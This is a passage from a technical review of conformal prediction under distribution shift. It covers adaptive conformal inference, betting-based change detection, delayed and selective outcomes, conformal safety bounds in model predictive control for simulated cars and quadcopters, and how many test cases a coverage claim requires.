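The right step size depends on how fast the data change, which the engineer rarely knows. Gui and colleagues list several successors to ACI that address this problem. Zaffran and colleagues combine ACI predictors with different step sizes, and Gibbs and Candès later published a version that adapts the step size as it runs. Conformal PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control adds a correction for accumulated misses and a forecast of future residuals. Other methods bound a loss over every stretch of time, but Gui and colleagues point out that such a bound does not by itself imply coverage.

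Recent work places more emphasis on how quickly coverage recovers after a distribution shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow recovery to how existing methods retrain and update. Its method adjusts past predictions so that coverage can return to its target soon after a shift.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) instead keeps a threshold until the record of misses shows it is out of date, then recalibrates. The check compares the observed share of residuals below the threshold in a block of recent data with the expected share. After a sudden change, the observed share jumps. If coverage oscillates, good and bad periods can cancel out in an average that starts from a fixed date, so the check uses the largest deviation across many possible blocks.

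### Conformal test martingales

An engineer may want to detect changes in the data as well as adjust her intervals. She can monitor either αₜ or the misses of the original, uncorrected intervals. Both are more informative than the coverage of ACI's intervals, which ACI keeps near 95% however the data change.

The rank argument behind split conformal prediction also gives a test for change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe it as a gambler who bets against exchangeability:

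1. For each new specimen, compute a p-value, the share of all residuals so far that are at least as large as the new one (with ties broken at random). If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Before seeing the p-value, choose ε = −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones, or 0 to sit out.
3. Multiply the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
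4. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches a threshold c.

Under exchangeability the p-values are uniform and average 0.5, so each factor averages 1 and the gambler has no expected gain. This makes the wealth a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so raising an alarm only when it reaches 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole life of the model.

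Suppose the altered cement makes every new residual larger than the median of the old ones. The p-values then lie between 0 and 0.5, and a gambler who always bets on small p-values reaches a wealth of 100 after a little over 20 specimens on average. In practice nobody knows which way to bet, so Prinster and colleagues spread the wealth over several strategies, which takes longer. A slow drift is harder to detect because the drifting residuals join the comparison set and make later ones look normal.

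A conformal test martingale can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the intervals. If the plant switches to easier recipes, residuals shrink and exchangeability fails, but coverage improves. WATCH handles such harmless changes by running two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, and when it grows, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration data with an estimated density ratio. The second uses the weighted residuals and raises the alarm. If only the second grows, Prinster and colleagues attribute the problem to a conditional shift. If both grow, the inputs may have moved too far for reweighting to help.

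Their example is a model that predicts sepsis risk. A somewhat younger set of patients would require only new weights, but a much older one would trigger the alarm. A new microbe that is unusually dangerous to children would also trigger it, but the input martingale would stay low. The diagnosis is less clear if the inputs and their relationship to the outcome change at once, as when winter arrived while the air-quality sensor was ageing. An inaccurate density ratio can also make the weighted martingale grow, since the false-alarm limit assumes that the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues note that earlier versions of the paper omitted an assumption that the theory needs. They have since added it and report that the experimental claims are unaffected.

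### Sequential tests of the miss rate

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) criticize martingale alarms for reacting to any departure from identically distributed data. They instead test whether the model's risk, its average loss, has increased by more than a tolerance. To monitor coverage, an engineer can set the loss to 1 when the prediction interval misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. The method requires a bounded loss, so it can use this one, but it can use squared error only if the outcomes are bounded.

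The engineer computes an upper confidence limit on the source risk from held-out source data. As outcomes arrive during operation, she updates a lower confidence limit on the average target risk so far. She raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. If each limit fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The target outcomes must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

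The lower limit must hold at all times simultaneously. An engineer who instead ran an ordinary test at the 5% level on each week's new data would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if no shift occurred.

A simple betting test shows how long detection can take. Suppose the engineer wants an alarm if the miss rate exceeds 5%. She starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each miss and by 0.842 after each hit, and raises the alarm when it reaches 20. As long as the chance of a miss is never above 5%, the average factor is at most 1, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. The alarm comes after about 25 outcomes on average if coverage drops to 80%, and after three outcomes if every interval misses.

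At 90% coverage, however, these factors make the wealth shrink on average, and the alarm may never sound. Factors of 2 and 0.947 suit a drop to 90%, but detection then takes about 160 outcomes. Although a tenfold loss of coverage can be detected quickly, a doubling of the miss rate can go undetected for months at a plant that tests one specimen a day.

A long record of good performance also delays the alarm if the test uses the average over all outcomes. After 2,000 batches with a miss rate of 5%, a jump to 20% takes about 300 more batches to raise the overall average to 7%, even if the engineer knows the rates exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of ever raising one. A classical result of Gary Lorden shows that the average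 wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ outcomes if each test has level δ. For an average of at least 1,000 outcomes, the betting test above needs a threshold of 1,000 instead of 20. It then takes about 55 outcomes instead of 25 to detect a drop in coverage to 80%.

### Detectors that use only inputs

All these tests require observed outcomes. A detector that examines only inputs can warn earlier, and a control system can use the warning to switch to a fallback. Such a detector cannot show that coverage holds, because a conditional shift may leave the distribution of inputs unchanged.

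*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) extends one such detector from classification to regression. The detector works on a network that is already trained. For each neuron, it combines the output with how much a small change in that output would alter the prediction's distance from the average prediction. A histogram records how often each combined value occurs on familiar data. A new input that puts many neurons into rarely seen states receives a high uncertainty score.

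Franke and colleagues compared the score with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks on ten public regression datasets. They made unfamiliar inputs by shifting real ones about four standard deviations in every variable. The score had the highest correlation with the label "unfamiliar" on six of the ten datasets. This was an easy test, since a simple check of each variable's range would often detect a shift that large. They also tuned their method on generated examples of the same kind of shift.

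On familiar data, the score had the lowest correlation with the model's squared error in seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues regard this as a sign that the score responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. A low score therefore gives an engineer no reason to expect a small error. Franke and colleagues also don't derive intervals from the score, so they make no claim about coverage.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) comes closer to monitoring errors. It tracks the distribution of the model's error during operation without observing outcomes, and raises an alarm only if the error increases significantly. It can therefore distinguish harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. But it also uses only inputs, so it can miss a conditional shift.

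### Late outcomes

The plant issues four weeks of further predictions before a 28-day strength is known. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse ACI when each outcome arrives τ steps after its prediction. They show that the method behaves like τ separate copies, each handling every τ-th prediction and learning only from its own results. The bound on the long-run deviation is therefore about τ times as large.

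With one batch a day and τ = 28, the earlier figure of 191/T becomes 5,348/T, which is still 53 percentage points after 10,000 days (about 27 years). The limit for undercoverage alone is again better. It allows at most 28 × 11 = 308 extra misses, so the miss rate after 10,000 days is no more than 8.1%, but few plants would wait that long for this assurance.

Other methods have a similar drawback. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates its level whenever a response arrives. If responses can be up to D rounds late, constants in its guarantees grow by a factor of D.

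In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the effect of a delay depended on how long past errors stayed informative. When errors were independent, delay made no difference because past errors did not help predict the next one. When errors were correlated, ACI gained from recent outcomes only if they arrived within the memory of the process, the time over which the correlation falls to about a third. For example, if a poor delivery of cement affects two weeks of production, test results that take four weeks will widen the intervals after the plant has moved on to the next delivery.

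El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden jumps in the average error, with a coverage target of 90%. After a jump of four standard deviations, coverage over the last 100 predictions was below 89% for 102 steps without extra delay, 131 steps with τ = 5 and 114 steps with τ = 40. These durations are a poor guide to the harm because the average counts each miss for 100 steps. They also don't reflect how far coverage fell, which was further when the delay was longer. El Halabi and Brandt chose the step size for each delay by its results in the same simulations, which an engineer could not do in advance.

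A sequential test remains valid when outcomes arrive late if the delays are independent of the misses. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a betting test that processes outcomes in the order they arrive and fixes each bet before the next batch arrives.

This condition can easily fail, for example if the laboratory reports a surprisingly weak specimen the same day but files ordinary results at the end of the month. The engineer's betting test would then receive three misses before any hit, multiply its wealth by 64 and raise an alarm, although coverage was 95% all along. She can prevent this by holding back every result until a fixed number of days after the pour.

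### Rare outcomes

If the plant can crush specimens from only one batch in ten, it should choose those batches at random. A sequential test on the tested batches then remains valid for all batches, but takes ten times as many batches to detect a loss of coverage. The betting test would take about 250 batches to detect a drop in coverage to 80%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to shorten the average time to detection while controlling the probability of a false alarm.

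Some methods choose which outcomes to obtain. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the method receives an outcome only if it requests it. If outcomes can arrive up to n rounds late, the method runs n interleaved copies of itself, and its bound on regret, the accumulated loss beyond that of the best fixed choice, grows by a factor of the cube root of n, which is about three for a delay of 28 rounds. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a system that cannot track every pending prediction and so loses some outcomes. Its method chooses which predictions to track, and for how long, together with the prediction sets.

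A small batch of target outcomes can also be used to recalibrate the old model. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) divides such a batch into two parts. One part is used to train a second model that predicts where the old model is likely to be wrong, and the other to calibrate the prediction sets. The usual marginal guarantee then applies, and the sets become larger where the second model predicts errors. The method is for classification, and like any calibration on a fixed batch, it does not protect against later shifts.

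### Outcomes only for some decisions

Coverage is hardest to correct or monitor when the prediction determines whether the outcome is observed. Suppose the plant uses predicted strength to approve 70% of its batches, crushes specimens from those and discards the rest untested. ACI then updates only on approved batches and keeps their miss rate near 5%. If the intervals miss 25% of the time for rejected batches, the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11%. The plant could not detect this from its records, and it might be discarding a lot of sound concrete.

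If the engineer crushes specimens from a random tenth of the rejected batches and counts each result ten times, her estimate of the overall miss rate is correct on average. More approved batches would not help, because their outcomes contain no information about the rejected ones. For 1,000 batches, random testing requires 30 extra tests and gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. She could distinguish a miss rate of 11% from one of 5%, but could not detect much smaller differences.

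For some decisions even random testing is expensive. When a model predicts that an engine has little life left, the operator removes the engine, and nobody learns when it would have failed. Outcomes are therefore missing for short predicted lives, where the maintenance decision depends most on the interval. To obtain them, the operator would have to run some of the removed engines to failure on a test stand.

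## Do the guarantees survive when a controller acts on the predictions?

An operator who removes engines based on a model's predictions affects which outcomes she later sees. In a control system, the predictions also affect which inputs the model receives next. A self-driving car predicts how it will respond to steering and where a pedestrian will walk, then chooses an action. That action changes the car's position, and therefore the model's next input.

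The controller can therefore cause a distribution shift by itself. Safety also requires the error bounds to hold at every step of a journey, but most of the guarantees so far apply to a single prediction or an average over many.

Selection alone can reduce coverage. Suppose an engineer has 20 candidate concrete recipes with the same true strength, and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 MPa. For a recipe chosen at random, an interval of ±5.9 MPa has 95% coverage. If she chooses the recipe with the highest predicted strength, she tends to get one that the model overestimates. Her interval then contains the true strength only if the model overestimates none of the 20 by more than 5.9 MPa, which has probability 0.975 to the power 20, or about 60%. This drop can occur even when the relationship between recipe and strength is unchanged and all 20 recipes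 lie well inside the training range.

A controller that searches through many plans makes the same kind of selection. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) warn in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* that planners can exploit a learned model's inaccuracies and behave unsafely as a result.

### A failure budget for every step

A car that replans ten times a second with 95% intervals would have a miss about every two seconds. To limit the chance of any miss, engineers commonly use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step. The bound holds even if misses are correlated, as errors at successive steps usually are. To keep the total probability to 10% over 15 steps, each step can have a miss probability of 0.1/15, or 0.67%.

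Bounds with 99.33% coverage need at least 149 calibration points and, if the errors are Gaussian, are 38% wider than 95% bounds. If the same 10% error budget is split evenly over 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.01%, and the minimum rises to 9,999 points.

The engineer can avoid splitting the budget if she treats a whole run as one data point. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) scores each run by its largest prediction error at any step. The usual quantile of these scores then bounds the errors at all steps of the next run together. Nine calibration runs are enough for a finite bound at 90%, however many steps a run has. But the runs must all have the same length and be exchangeable with the next one, which rules out changing the controller.

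Gaussian-process bounds don't need a separate failure probability for each step either, because they hold at all inputs simultaneously. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound that also remains valid after every model update. This bound requires a known limit on the norm of the true dynamics, which engineers can rarely supply.

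### Conformal bounds inside a planner

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. A reachable tube is the set of states the system could occupy at each step of the plan, given limits on the model's errors. If those limits hold and the whole tube avoids an obstacle, the system will avoid it too.

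Srinivasan and colleagues combine MPC with conformal prediction as follows:

1. Train one neural network to predict the next state from the current state and control input. Train another to predict the covariance matrix Σ of the first network's errors, which describes their likely size and direction.
2. For a planned state and control input, give each calibration point the weight ρ^d, where d is its distance from the planned point and ρ is at most 1. The planned point itself has weight 1.
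3. Score each calibration error e by √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), using the covariance predicted at the planned point.
4. Take the weighted quantile q of these scores at level 1 − αₖ, where αₖ is the failure budget for step k. The errors with scores of at most q form an ellipsoid.
5. Carry the ellipsoids forward through the plan to obtain the tube. Choose the plan and its feedback corrections together so that the tube stays clear of obstacles.

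Away from the data, the ellipsoids grow because the calibration weights shrink, which raises the weighted quantile, and they also grow if the second network predicts larger errors. With a budget of 0.67% per step, the ellipsoid is infinite unless the calibration weights add up to at least 149. If ρ were 0.5 and 4,250 calibration points all lay 5 units away, their weights would add up to only 133, so the ellipsoid would be infinite.

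The coverage guarantee comes from the theorem of Barber and colleagues for weighted data, which subtracts a gap for the shift between the calibration points and the new one. To bound this gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that errors change gradually over the state space. Specifically, the total variation distance between the score distributions at two points is at most a constant ε times the distance between the points. The failure probability at step k is then at most

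αₖ + 2 × (weighted average of the total variation distances) + an allowance for the width of the tube.

Even small distances quickly raise the failure probability that the guarantee allows. If the weighted average is 0.01, the failure probability at each step can be as high as 2.67% before the allowance for the tube, and the probability of at least one failure in 15 steps can reach 40%. At 0.03, the 15-step bound reaches 100%, so the guarantee is vacuous.

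The engineer cannot learn ε for a region where she has no data, just as she could not learn a slope limit for old concrete from young specimens. The assumption is also stricter than the word "gradually" suggests. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the true dynamics as deterministic, so the model's error at each point is a fixed number. The total variation distance between two different fixed numbers is 1, however close they are, so the assumption, read literally, fails even for smooth dynamics. It could hold for a noisy system if the noise were large compared with the change in error between neighbouring points.

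The theorem also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the system visits. But the planner computes its ellipsoids from the calibration data and tends to choose plans with narrow tubes, so the data influence which states the system visits. The planner may steer the system towards states where the ellipsoids are too small by chance, much as the engineer favoured recipes that her model overestimated. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that adding observations during operation may violate independence, but they consider their bound adequate for large calibration sets.

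### The cost of replanning

The 10% budget covers one plan of 15 steps, but the controller replaces that plan after its first step. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore apply the union bound again, to the first step of every plan. Even without shift, R plans can fail with probability up to R × 0.67%. The guaranteed probability of safety is 90% after 15 plans, 50% after 75 and zero after 150. In their car simulations, one plan took about 0.13 seconds to compute on average, so 150 plans take about 19 seconds to compute.

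The union bound is pessimistic, but the chance of a miss still accumulates over many steps. If each step had an independent 0.67% chance of a miss, the chance of no miss in 150 steps would be only 37%. A miss does not necessarily cause a crash, since the car may be far from any obstacle or the error may push it away from one. To guarantee 90% over 150 plans, the engineer would have to allow at most a 0.067% chance of a miss per step, and the calibration weights would have to add up to at least 1,499.

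To plan quickly, the software also approximates the nonlinear dynamics with linear ones. It omits the theory's allowance for the resulting error, which Srinivasan and colleagues describe as small in practice.

### Simulated cars and a quadcopter

Srinivasan and colleagues compared their controller with ordinary MPC, which trusts the learned model completely, and with a version that uses balls instead of ellipsoids. The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten:

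| Simulation | Ordinary MPC | Balls | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inside its training region | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Car crossing a gap in its training data | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Quadcopter near an untrained region | 4 | – | 8 |

Inside the training region, more than 99.33% of the car's one-step errors fell within the ellipsoids, as intended. In the second test, the training data left a gap 4 metres wide that every route had to cross. In the gap, the simulator pulled the steering towards an obstacle and changed the car's acceleration. The steering force switched on abruptly at the edge of the gap, whereas the theory assumes gradual change.

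The most informative result comes from another car simulation, in which the start and goal both lay outside the training region. The prediction errors at first fell outside the ellipsoids and returned inside them only as the controller added new observations to its calibration set. The bounds therefore failed at the start of the drive through unfamiliar conditions, when they mattered most. The car still reached its goal reliably, so reaching the goal is not evidence that the bounds held.

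Coverage recovered faster with 2,250 initial calibration points than with 4,250. New observations shift the quantile of a small set more, so starting with a lot of old data can slow the recovery.

The quadcopter had to fly around a sphere. The sphere's outer shell, 0.2 metres thick, was missing from the training data and had a stronger downward pull. One of the two failures with ellipsoids was a numerical problem that caused no collision. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the tubes may need to expand faster, although they had deliberately made the uncertainty estimates less conservative for this test. Ten runs are too few to establish a 90% success rate, and the difference between eight and ten successes for the car could easily be due to chance.

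### Pedestrians who react to the car

In those simulations, the controller changed which states occurred but not how the vehicle responded in each state. A pedestrian, however, may behave differently because the car has changed its plan. The car needs a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path to plan, but the correct radius depends on how the pedestrian reacts to the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. If the predictor does not take the car's plan as an input, the controller itself causes a conditional shift.

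Their method changes the plan in small stages. It starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres, and carries out the resulting plan many times. It then computes a quantile q of the largest deviations from the predicted path. Before adopting a new plan, it enlarges q to

q + β × (largest change in the control input at any step),

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for a given change of plan. The new plan depends on the new radius and vice versa, so the paper also derives conditions under which both settle down.

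The constant β comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian. Suppose the car updates its speed every 0.1 seconds, and each extra 1 m/s moves the pedestrian's next position by at most 5 cm. If the car's acceleration changes by up to 1 m/s² at every step, the pedestrian's path can move by about 0.95 metres over 20 steps and 3.9 metres over 40. If differences in the pedestrian's position also grow from step to step, β can increase exponentially with the length of the plan.

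Pedestrians also make decisions that no Lipschitz constant describes well. A pedestrian who sees the car speed up slightly may stay on the kerb instead of crossing, so a tiny change in the car's plan can move the pedestrian's path by several metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues themselves give the decision to cross as an example of interaction. No finite β covers such jumps if changes of plan can be arbitrarily small, so an engineer would have to rule out very small changes before she could choose a large enough β.

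The method also needs a lot of data, because its correction for sampling error requires about 600 runs of each plan to give 95% confidence that a particular calibration set yields at least 95% coverage. Using the Beta distribution of coverage under split conformal prediction reduces this to 59, but each run is still a complete encounter with a pedestrian.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A controller can stop using the model in unfamiliar conditions instead of widening the model's bounds. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) predict a pedestrian's path with ten small networks and measure how much the networks' predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a conformal threshold, the car switches to a fallback that avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at a known maximum speed.

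That maximum speed is much easier to check than a radius for a distribution shift, because an engineer can look up how fast people run. The switch is the weaker part of the design, because conformal prediction guarantees only how often the detector raises a false alarm on familiar behaviour. The detector can still miss unfamiliar behaviour if the networks all make the same wrong prediction.

In simulations with real pedestrian paths, the detector raised false alarms 4.4% of the time and identified 91.3% of unfamiliar behaviour. To create the unfamiliar cases, Contreras and colleagues altered the paths so that the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. The adaptive controller avoided every collision in its 20 simulations. With normal pedestrians, it got past them in 60% of cases, compared with 70% for a controller that always relied on the networks. A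 controller that always used the fallback was safe but never reached its goal.

An earlier controller by Lindemann and colleagues, which adds ordinary conformal margins to the predicted path, also got past normal pedestrians in 60% of cases. It failed to avoid collisions when the pedestrian ran at the car, because it had calibrated its margins on normal behaviour.

The fallback can prevent a collision only if it starts early enough. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop. A pedestrian running towards it at 5 m/s covers another 10 metres in that time, so the car has to start braking while they are more than 20 metres apart. If the detector responds later, the fallback may have no safe action left. Prajapat and colleagues avoid a similar problem by accepting a plan only if it leads back to a known safe set under every dynamics model that their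 bounds allow.

The chance of at least one false alarm from a detector grows over time, as does the chance that an error bound fails at least once. Contreras and colleagues also tested their detector on Trajectron++, a larger model that predicts the movement of road users, with a false-alarm rate of about 4% per data point. When they counted a path as unfamiliar if any of its points raised an alarm, 13.9% of 6,230 normal paths were wrongly flagged. The detector identified 211 of 230 altered paths (91.7%). Lowering the alarm rate per point would reduce false alarms, but the detector would probably miss more altered paths.

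### A shield with adaptive intervals

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) check individual actions instead of whole plans. Their shield works with a controller trained by trial and error, in simulated robots whose friction, mass and other properties change between episodes. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several possible actions and predicts the next state for each. It accepts an action only if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the required distance by more than 2Γ, where Γ is an error bound from adaptive conformal inference. The factor of two allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle. If no action passes, the shield uses the one with the highest safety score.

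Their theorem assumes that the prediction error is at most Γ with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. It concludes that the long-run rate of safety violations is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ allows for steps at which no action passes and can be anything from 0 to 1. With the paper's δ of 2%, the limit is 2% if an action always passes and 11.8% if ε̄ is 10%.

Adaptive conformal inference controls only the average miss rate, so it does not satisfy the proof's assumption of coverage at each step. Kwon and colleagues concede that data from successive steps are not exchangeable, and they calibrate within each episode to reduce the problem, but the proof still relies on that assumption.

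A similar conclusion about the average holds without that assumption. If the shield's other assumptions hold, a violation can occur only when the error exceeds Γ or no action passes. The long-run violation rate is therefore at most the long-run miss rate plus the share of steps at which no action passes. Adaptive conformal inference controls the miss rate if it updates after every step. Steps at which Γ is infinite count as steps at which no action passes.

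An average violation rate of 2% still allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps, which is a lot for a robot that can injure someone. The shield also runs without the conformal bound for the first 100 steps of each episode while it collects calibration data, so a robot on an unfamiliar surface lacks that protection when it has the least data about the friction.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield with hidden properties outside their training range. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield balanced task performance and safety better than six existing methods. But they warn that probabilistic guarantees can create false confidence when their assumptions don't hold, and they recommend using the shield as only one layer of protection.

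### Models that choose their own inputs

Sometimes the engineer knows exactly how the model's predictions affect the next input, because she wrote the procedure that chooses it. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this knowledge to restore coverage. Its main application is protein design, in which a model trained on measured proteins proposes a new one. In the resulting shift, which the paper calls feedback covariate shift, the distribution of the new input depends on the training data, but the relation of outcome to input stays the same.

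Their method extends weighted conformal prediction. The weight of a point x is

(density with which the procedure would choose x, given the other data) / (density of x in the training data).

The condition "given the other data" distinguishes this from ordinary covariate shift. If specimen i had been the new one, the model would have trained on all the other specimens and might have favoured different recipes. The weight for specimen i must therefore come from a model trained without it. With these weights, the intervals have guaranteed marginal coverage in finite samples, whatever model the engineer uses.

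To compute the weights exactly, she has to retrain the model many times, because each possible outcome for the new input gives a different training set. With 100 training specimens and 200 possible strengths, she needs about 20,000 fits. She can avoid the retraining by holding out a calibration set that influences neither the model nor the choice of recipe. Relative to that set, the shift is an ordinary covariate shift, and one trained model is enough. If she drew the original recipes at random from a known list, she also knows the density ratio exactly.

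The procedure must choose its inputs with some randomness, since a rule that always takes the best recipe from a continuous range has no density. Suppose it chooses recipes with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted strength in MPa). With λ = 0.5, it is 12 times as likely to choose a recipe as one whose predicted strength is 5 MPa lower, and with λ = 1, it is 148 times as likely. A larger λ leads to stronger concrete if the model is right, but it concentrates the weights on a few specimens and makes infinite intervals more likely. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose a setting such as λ, so that the engineer can see how much certainty she gives up for a higher prediction.

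A controller makes many such choices in succession. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to this case, where each new input may depend on all earlier data while the relation of outcome to input stays fixed. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because the rank argument requires a sum over every order in which the procedure could have met the chosen points. With 100 initial points, this sum covers about 10,000 orders for each point after three choices and more than 10¹⁸ after ten.

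A vehicle's controller chooses an action but not the state that follows, so the density of the next input depends on the unknown dynamics. An engineer who estimates the density ratio loses the finite-sample guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this estimation is especially difficult in high dimensions.

She can avoid needing to know the dynamics by weighting whole runs. Suppose the old and new controllers both choose actions at random with known probabilities, and the car and pedestrian respond to the same history in the same way under both. Their response probabilities then cancel, so the density ratio for a run is the product of the action probability ratios at each step. This works even if the pedestrian reacts abruptly, as long as the old controller sometimes took the actions that the new one favours.

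The product grows quickly with the length of the run. If the new controller is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 15 actions, the run has a weight of about 440, and a finite 95% bound needs roughly 8,300 calibration runs. If each action is only 1.05 times as likely, the weight is about 2.1 and 40 runs are enough. An engineer who changes the controller a little at a time can therefore keep a guarantee for short runs, but must collect new runs as the changes add up.

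## How should a coverage claim be tested before safety-critical use?

The controller with ellipsoids drove the simulated car across the gap in its training data in all ten runs. Ten successes in ten independent trials only support a claim that the success rate is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence, because a controller that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. The same arithmetic applies when an engineer tests prediction intervals on cases from the target population before anyone relies on them. She can count how often the intervals contain the true value, but the number of cases limits the coverage she can claim.

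### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the intervals are fixed before the test, each misses with probability p, and the n test cases are independent. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit on p is the miss rate at which the observed number of misses, or fewer, would have a probability of 5%. Any higher miss rate would make the result less likely still, so the engineer can rule it out with 95% confidence. If there are no misses, the limit solves

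(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Showing with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% takes 59 test cases without a miss. Showing at the same confidence that it is at least 99.9% takes 2,995 cases without a miss, or about 4,740 with one miss. The crushing tests, with 184 hits out of 200, support a coverage of at least about 88%.

This test measures the coverage of the intervals the engineer will actually use, not an average over calibration sets. It is hard to pass, though. Intervals with a true coverage of exactly 95% pass a test for 95% coverage at most 5% of the time. The table shows how often better intervals pass:

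| Misses allowed | Cases needed for 95% coverage | Chance of passing if true coverage is 97% | Chance of passing if true coverage is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 40% | 98% |

An engineer who needs to demonstrate 95% coverage should build intervals with a higher nominal level, such as 99%, and plan a test that allows a few misses. If the intervals' true coverage is 97%, she would need roughly 600 test cases for an 80% chance of passing.

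If she can get 59 target outcomes, she could use them to calibrate the intervals instead of testing them. She cannot do both with the same outcomes, because a width has to be tested on cases that were not used to set it. Setting the half-width to the largest of the 59 residuals gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence by construction, as shown earlier with the Beta distribution. Calibration cannot fail in the way a test can, but one bad prediction may make every interval too wide to use.

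A developer should not keep revising the intervals and retesting them until a version passes. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an inadequate version, testing five such versions, each on a fresh set, has up to a 23% chance of producing at least one pass. Reusing the same cases is worse, because each revision can adapt to them.

### Correlated cases

The binomial calculation assumes independent cases, and engineering data often come in clusters. Twenty specimens from one pour share the same cement delivery and the same weather, so if one misses its interval, the others probably will too. If each cluster has m cases and misses within a cluster have correlation ρ, the n cases are worth roughly

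n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 specimens from ten pours and ρ = 0.2, that is about 42. If none of them misses, the test supports about 93% coverage, while 200 independent specimens would support 98.5%. If specimens from the same pour always hit or miss together, the test has only ten independent cases and supports 74%.

A test without misses provides no estimate of ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each pour as one observation. The engineer can test one random specimen from each of 59 pours, or she can define success for a whole cluster, such as an engine with at least 95% of its readings inside their intervals. Fifty-nine successes in 59 engines would support the claim that at least 95% of engines meet this standard. The turbine-temperature study by Barry-Straume and colleagues used many readings but only six test engines, and six successes in six would support a rate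 of just 61%.

### Splitting the data by asset

Clustering can also invalidate the calibration. Lawal and colleagues measured this on the turbofan data, where each engine contributes many successive operating cycles. They calibrated one version on whole engines that the model had not trained on. For the other, they drew calibration rows at random, so most engines had cycles in both the training and calibration sets. They tested both versions on the same engines, which were new to the model and had the same kind of fault as the training engines. The width is a share of the outcome range, and the worst band is the range of remaining life with the lowest coverage.

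| Method | Coverage, by engine | Coverage, by row | Worst band, by engine | Worst band, by row | Width, by engine | Width, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 66% | 50% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% | 54% | 48% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% | 74% | 52% |
| Weighted conformalized quantile regression | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% | 54% | 49% |

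A model predicts an engine more accurately if it has already trained on other cycles from that engine. The calibration residuals were therefore smaller than the residuals on new engines, which made q too small. Row-level calibration had lower coverage for all four methods, but anyone who judged the intervals by width would have mistaken the narrower ones for an improvement.

An engineer who also drew her test rows at random would not have discovered the problem. Her test residuals would have been too small for the same reason, and measured coverage would have been near 95%. All rows from a given engine must go into the same set, whether training, calibration or test.

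The right unit for splitting the data depends on where the model will be used. If a concrete plant will use it on later pours, the unit is the pour. If a company will use it at new plants, the unit is the plant. A thousand specimens from three plants then provide only three independent examples of how plants differ. Even when a split keeps each engine's data together, cycles from the same calibration engine are correlated, so the exact rank argument does not apply to the pooled cycles. It does apply if the engineer calibrates on one randomly chosen cycle per engine and wants coverage for a randomly chosen cycle of a new engine. A finite 95% interval then requires at least 19 calibration engines.

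### Settings chosen on source data

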